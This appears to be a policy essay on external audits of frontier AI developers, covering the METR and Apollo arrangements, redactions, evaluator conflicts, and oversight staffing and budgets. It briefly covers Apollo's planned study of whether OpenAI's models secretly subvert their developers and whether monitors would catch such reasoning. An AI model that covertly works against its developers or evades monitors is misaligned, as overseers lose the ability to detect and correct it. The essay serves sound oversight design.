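Developers have so far chosen their own evaluators. In October, CNA relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open during the negotiations. The table compares the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October with those of OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research.

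| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | A narrow investigation, at present of the chemical and biological chapter in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than the first tier | No approval needed; the evaluator may publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Six METR staff with company laptops, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk teams | Similar to the second tier |
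| OpenAI and Apollo | Six Apollo staff for four months, limited to agreed claims, models and periods | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |

METR still cannot access Anthropic's customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. The company encourages its staff to speak to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

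Apollo will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers.
2. Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo's first report will cover the first claim, and its second report will cover the other three. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to interview but cannot choose them.

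OpenAI's other agreements differ a good deal. METR will search for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and may set its own priorities within that run. This freedom suits a search for unknown faults better than a fixed list of claims. Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion but that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer shows some independence, but an overseer should still hesitate to appoint Goodfire as OpenAI's auditor.

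In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the November agreements fell well short of this. Only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that they have a process for obtaining statements about what they learn informally.

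The rule about unapproved employees is more restrictive than it may seem. Suppose five of the 100 people on a project know that a grader is faulty. An auditor who interviews ten people at random has about a 42% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If all 100 can approach the auditor privately, and each of the five has a 20% chance of doing so, the auditor has about a 67% chance of hearing about the fault. Requiring the auditor to tell the company about each contact would probably deter most of the five. METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, and an overseer should make that a condition of any audit it relies on.

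Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But the law gives those inspectors access, and the bank cannot choose or remove them. Even so, they can grow too close to the bank. A 2009 review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned from David Beim, a finance professor, found that the New York Fed's supervisors were often too deferential to the banks they watched. An evaluator that stays by invitation has more reason to be deferential, so an overseer should replace members of an embedded team from time to time.

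### What they may publish

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can redact limited kinds of information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists these as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

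OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence even if a conclusion depends on it. Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusion. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it could delay a true warning, especially about a fault that only the company's records could prove.

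METR's October proposal called for timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access, terms that were severely tested three weeks later.

### The redacted report on Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staff numbers, and held about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

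METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice confirming that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could share those conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

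Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a fuller statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that a detailed account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks METR was worried about.

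The second part of his argument is worth taking seriously, since a safety report that speeds up a race is a poor safety measure. But the same redaction serves both the public interest and the company's commercial interest, so an outsider cannot tell which one led the company to redact in a borderline case.

Readers can assess some parts of the report better than others. METR published a calculation from benchmark scores that put the recent rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices of method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers have much less evidence for checking METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, or its statement that it saw no major obstacle to further progress. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic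 removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Redaction does the most damage when evidence is this ambiguous, because another expert who saw it might well have reached a different conclusion. A trustworthy summary would be nearly as good as the original if the evidence pointed clearly one way.

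METR criticised Anthropic despite the redactions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration under way. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to want a less critical report.

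The episode is also not a fair test of the terms announced in October. McCandlish said the work had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. For this report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the new terms allow it to redact only defined categories. How much this limits redaction will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets those categories.

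An overseer can avoid much of the dispute by reading the full report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies publish a redacted version while boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the complete one. The overseer could ask a second evaluator to examine the withheld evidence and say publicly whether it supports the conclusion. This would answer McCandlish's concern about competitors if the overseer can keep the full report confidential.

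Faults in shared inputs need a stricter rule. Evaluators, like suppliers, should be free to report these faults to the overseer without the developer's approval and despite any confidentiality agreement. The report only needs to identify the input, its version and the error, so it would rarely reveal anything about the developer's own models.

### Evaluators who audit their own tools

Evaluators often write the tests that developers use and then review the safety cases that rely on those tests. Accountants call this a self-review threat. The law that created the PCAOB bars an auditor from keeping a client's books or designing its accounting system, because the auditor would then be checking its own work.

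METR's time horizon is one example. OpenAI lists it among the independent evaluations of GPT-5, and METR says its own time-horizon estimates informed its impression of Anthropic's models when it reviewed the company's 2025 sabotage report. METR is open about the measure's limits and in March 2026 corrected an error in it. But METR would be unlikely to find any remaining fault in the measure during a review, since it would probably have already fixed any fault it could see.

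Apollo could face the same difficulty. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage in July. Its new assignment covers the claim that strong evaluations do not provoke subversion. If OpenAI supports that claim with Apollo's earlier tests, someone other than Apollo should judge whether those tests were strong.

Serving several developers causes a different problem. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, got the company's approval to disclose any non-public information, and then wrote one public report. An evaluator in this position can notice that two companies share a dataset, which the companies themselves may not know. But if it learns this from one company's confidential files, it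 may not be free to tell the other. A weakness in the evaluator's method would also affect its view of every company.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it used some non-public material that Anthropic had shared during other collaborations. This made the review better informed, but it also means the review and those collaborations are not fully separate sources.

A complete ban on self-review would be impractical while so few people have the necessary skills. The people who wrote a virology test may know more about its weaknesses than anyone else, so an auditor should ask them. They can explain the test and hand over its records while another organisation re-marks the answers and signs the conclusion. Each evaluator should also publish a list of the tests it has written, the developers it has served, any money or free computing it has received from them, and any research it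 has done with them.

The overseer can assign one team that had no part in writing the shared tests to audit them for all the developers, because that team needs to see how each developer uses them. Different teams would audit each developer's results, so that one team's blind spot would not affect all five safety cases. If the only organisation qualified to examine a test also wrote it, the overseer should record that the test has had no independent check and give less weight to every claim that depends on it.

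## Staff, money and time: what an oversight body can cover

If one team audits the shared tests and others audit each developer's results, the overseer needs many people with rare skills. Auditing six developers could take about nine auditors if the overseer checks each shared input once, or about 72 if it rechecks every input for each safety case. Both figures rest on invented assumptions, and a more thorough audit would need many more people.

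### Current staff and budgets

Britain's AISI is the largest public body of its kind. Its parent department, DSIT (2026), reported in July that AISI had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models. The government's 2025 spending plans gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October.

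AISI's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that a loan brings this year's total to about $15 million, and that AISI has more than three times as many staff.

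The table compares these bodies with the EU's AI Office, an independent evaluator and two nuclear regulators. The figures for the last four are approximate.

| Body | Staff | Money | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Over 100 technical staff | £240 million from 2025, with £120 million more announced | More than 30 models tested by mid-2026 |
| CAISSI | Less than a third of AISI's | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Four published evaluations expected in 2027 |
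| EU AI Office | Over 125, including lawyers and policy staff | Commission budget, with €9 million offered for outside technical help in 2025 | General-purpose models sold in the EU, among other duties |
| METR | Dozens | Donations, including $17 million pledged in 2024 | Reviews of a few developers |
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | 700 | Mostly charges to operators | 35 licensed sites |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | 2,800 | Over $900 million a year, mostly from fees | 95 power reactors, plus other nuclear uses |

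CAISSI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has asked Congress for more money. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, it requested $16 million and 34 posts on top of CAISSI's existing $11 million. NIST expected CAISSI to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it. (A later presentation, Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, gave the proposed total as $28 million instead of $27 million.)

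About a third of the increase would go to pay and benefits, and much of the rest to research contracts, equipment and outside services. NIST also assumed that the 34 new posts would be vacant for a quarter of the first year, so they would supply the equivalent of 25 full-time staff. The increase comes to about $640,000 per full-time equivalent.

Most of the new specialists would earn between about $144,000 and $169,000. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that people with these skills could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House committee has approved a bill that would give the centre $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million.

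### What nuclear regulators spend

Britain's nuclear regulator has about 20 staff for each licensed site, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has about 30 for each power reactor. These ratios overstate the effort per site, because both regulators also do other work, such as overseeing the transport of nuclear material. At the same ratios, an overseer of six AI developers would have 120 to 180 staff.

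Nuclear operators pay for most of their own oversight. The NRC charges them more than $5 million a year for each power reactor, and bills applicants a little over $300 for each hour its staff spend on a review. At that rate, a 12-person-week (480-hour) audit of an AI safety case would cost about $150,000, a very small expense for a company that spends billions on computing.

Nuclear reviews are far too slow for AI. British regulators took about five years to assess the Chinese-designed UK HPR1000 reactor. In 2020, the NRC completed its safety review of NuScale's first small reactor after about 41 months. It approved a more powerful version in 2025 after about 22 months, partly because staff could build on the first review. A body overseeing AI could save time in the same way when a developer's new safety case repeats arguments from an earlier one, as long as it checks what has changed.

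### An illustrative workload

Suppose six firms each make four major releases a year and file a safety case for each. Auditing the results and argument in one case takes 12 person-weeks, so the 24 cases take 288. If each auditor works 44 weeks a year, this part of the work needs about 6.5 staff.

The 24 cases also share 15 inputs, each of which takes 8 person-weeks to check. Checking every input separately for each case would take 2,880 person-weeks (15 × 8 × 24) and need about 65 staff. Checking each input once and applying the findings to all the cases would take 120 person-weeks and need fewer than three staff.

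The total depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Person-weeks a year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Each input checked once | 408 | 9 |
| Every input checked again for every case | 3,168 | 72 |
| The same, but each case uses only five of the 15 inputs | 1,248 | 28 |
| Each input checked once, with two four-week reviews after updates | 528 | 12 |
| Each input checked once, with 28 person-weeks per case | 792 | 18 |
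| Each input checked once, with 104 person-weeks per case | 2,616 | 59 |

The last two rows are based on the effort that went into real investigations. METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took about 28 person-weeks, and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI provides for about 104. A twelve-person-week audit would therefore be fairly quick. Once the overseer stops repeating input checks, the number of staff depends most on the depth of each output audit.

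Using NIST's $640,000 per person as a rough guide, nine staff would cost about $6 million a year and 72 would cost about $46 million. CAISI could afford nine from its present budget if it did nothing else, but it could not afford 72 even with the increase NIST has requested.

Nine auditors is also too few in practice. Auditors spend part of the year on training, hiring and writing guidance. If that left only 26 weeks for audits, the overseer would need 16 auditors. Releases tend to come in bursts, because developers respond to each other. If eight of the 24 cases arrived together and had to be audited within a month, the overseer would need about 24 people. A team of nine might also include only one biologist, who could fall ill or leave.

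### Choosing what to check

An overseer with too few staff has to leave some claims unchecked. Priority goes first to cases where a false conclusion could lead to the most deaths, then to those whose faults would affect the most other claims. A grader used to support six claims about biological weapons would come before a firm's own test of whether its chatbot gives bad financial advice.

If the overseer always followed this order, firms could predict which of their cases nobody would read. Suppose it can fully audit about eight of the 24 cases. It could choose four by risk and give each of the other 20 a one-in-five chance of selection when the developer files it. A firm with four of those 20 cases would then have a 59% chance of at least one audit during the year. The overseer can also choose some of the claims within each case at random. It must keep the selection secret until the firm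 has filed, since firms could exploit advance notice, as KPMG did with leaked inspection lists.

Random selection also shows how often the lower-priority cases are wrong, which an overseer cannot learn by auditing only the riskiest ones. The estimate would take years to become precise. If the overseer audited 12 randomly chosen cases over three years and found no serious fault, up to 22% of such cases could still be faulty.

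The oversight body should also review a safety case, even if the lottery doesn't select it, when an earlier finding lapses or a score is close to the danger threshold. The depth of the review should depend on what prompted it. Confirming that a new filter works may take only two days, but a new way of training the model may require another audit.

The overseer can borrow people with rare expertise. Kratsios wants CAISI to recruit specialists for "tours of duty", after which they would return to other work. A specialist on loan from a developer should not audit that developer or its competitors, which rules out much of the work the overseer needs done. Academics and national laboratory staff have fewer such conflicts, but may need training in testing AI models.

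Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations subcontract or form consortia when none of them has all the necessary skills. Overseers in different countries could do the same. If Britain, the EU and the United States each need a virologist for a third of the year, they could share one full-time post. But all three would rely on one person's judgement, so a second virologist should occasionally repeat some of the work.

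### Which checks fit before a release

Three auditors would take four weeks to complete a 12-person-week audit. A developer may change its model several times in that time, and it loses customers with every week of delay. The overseer therefore has to decide what it must know before release and what can wait. The times below are rough estimates.

| Check | Time needed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the shared inputs | Weeks or months | Before any developer files a case that uses them |
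| Confirm which model the firm tested | A day | Before release |
| Check the test environment's connections, and the grader on known answers | Two days | Before the tests begin |
| Trace the main claims to their evidence | One to two weeks | During training, with an update before release |
| Rerun tests that are a claim's only support | One to three weeks | Before release |
| Rerun a random sample of the other tests | Several weeks | After release, unless earlier reruns found errors |
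| Run a trial with novices | Months | On an earlier model, then after release |
| Compare incidents with the firm's predictions | Continuous | After release |

The input audits take longest, but the overseer can finish them before a new model exists. It can also read the safety case's argument during training. OpenAI's guidelines already call for safety documentation before certain training runs proceed, and an overseer could ask for it then. That would leave most of the final weeks for tests that require the finished model.

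Leaving a check until after the release is reasonable only if the developer can still act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. An overseer should therefore complete more of these checks before an open-weight release. If a developer's staff start using a powerful model months before the public does, the overseer should also check claims about internal use earlier.

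Shortening a test to meet the deadline can also change the result. In July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget tests could lead developers and policymakers to underestimate what a model can do in a cyberattack. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If the overseer can run only a small test before the release, it should report the computing budget with the score and treat a low score as provisional.

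For the period after release, Brundage and colleagues recommend deep periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, and automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a model's settings. An automated check could send the same several hundred prompts every night and alert an auditor when the answers change. It would detect a new model version within a day, but someone would still have to work out whether the change mattered.

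### AI tools as audit labour

AI tools can take over much of an auditor's reading. If a person needs six minutes to read a transcript, reading 10,000 takes 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. With the AI search described earlier, people would read only 700 of them, in 70 hours. AI tools can also compare safety cases for copied passages, find claims without evidence, and write the code to repeat a test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive for a developer to share directly.

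Checking the AI tools reduces the saving. Suppose the overseer uses three tools that together halve the 288 person-weeks of output audits to 144, and spends 8 person-weeks checking each one. The net saving is 120 person-weeks, or the work of fewer than three staff. That is still worthwhile, and the saving would be larger if each audit were more thorough.

The checking is necessary because an AI tool used in every audit is another shared input. An AI model that doesn't recognise a certain kind of fault may miss it in all 24 safety cases, not just in one as a tired human auditor might. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, for example, engineers found many overly lenient tests that the AI agents missed. A developer that knew which model the overseer used could also run drafts of its safety case through that model until the model flagged no faults.

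The overseer can test its tools with planted faults, as it would test a grader, and have people read a random sample of what the tools passed. Running an open-weight model on its own computers would keep confidential files in-house and prevent a supplier from changing the model during an audit, but that model might be less capable than the ones under review.

An overseer that uses AI also has to buy computing time or accept it free from the company under investigation, as METR did from OpenAI. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, is to receive up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The lab will not audit those companies, but an overseer that accepted that much support would find the support hard to replace. An overseer should pay for its own computing, even if it can then afford less.

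### Government staff or licensed auditors

CAISI's history supports Brundage and colleagues' doubts about relying on governments alone. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and his replacement resigned within months. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, though it continued to test models internally. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. An overseer whose leaders and publication rules change this often will struggle to keep good staff, even if it pays well.

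Britain's experience is more encouraging. Transformer notes that the safety information OpenAI published on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published on Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISSI. AISI's larger budget probably accounts for much of the difference. The comparison also relies on what the developers chose to publish, and CAISSI may have found weaknesses that it reported privately. But AISI's findings show that a government can employ people who find faults the developers consider worth reporting, although AISI has no power to make a developer fix them.

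Licensing private auditors would not increase the number of virologists or cyberattack experts, because the new firms would recruit from the same small group as AISI, CAISSI and the developers. They could, however, offer higher pay than a government can. A change of minister would affect them less than it would a government body, but they would be at greater risk of losing a client unless the overseer assigned and paid them.

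The overseer would also have to judge the auditors' work. If it only read their reports, it could be as poorly informed as the FAA was about Boeing's flight-control software. One proposal in Congress would have CAISSI license the auditors of AI developers. Without more technical staff, CAISSI would have little basis for refusing or withdrawing a licence.

By the workload estimate, the overseer would need fewer expert staff if licensed auditors examined all 24 cases. It would still spend a week reading each report, repeat six of the audits in full and check the 15 shared inputs itself. If each audit takes 12 person-weeks, the overseer would need about five staff instead of nine. If each takes 104, it would need about 17 instead of 59. Licensing therefore saves the most staff when audits are deep, but even then the overseer needs a technical team larger than many government offices now have.

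That team should keep the input audits, because a private auditor assigned to one developer has little reason to spend eight weeks checking a test for everyone else. Private firms already write tests for governments. In October, Scale AI partnered with CAISSI to publish DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). If developers and their auditors adopt DualChem too, an error in its answers could affect the developer's score, the auditor's rerun and the government's test. The overseer would need someone on staff who knows enough chemistry to find such an error.
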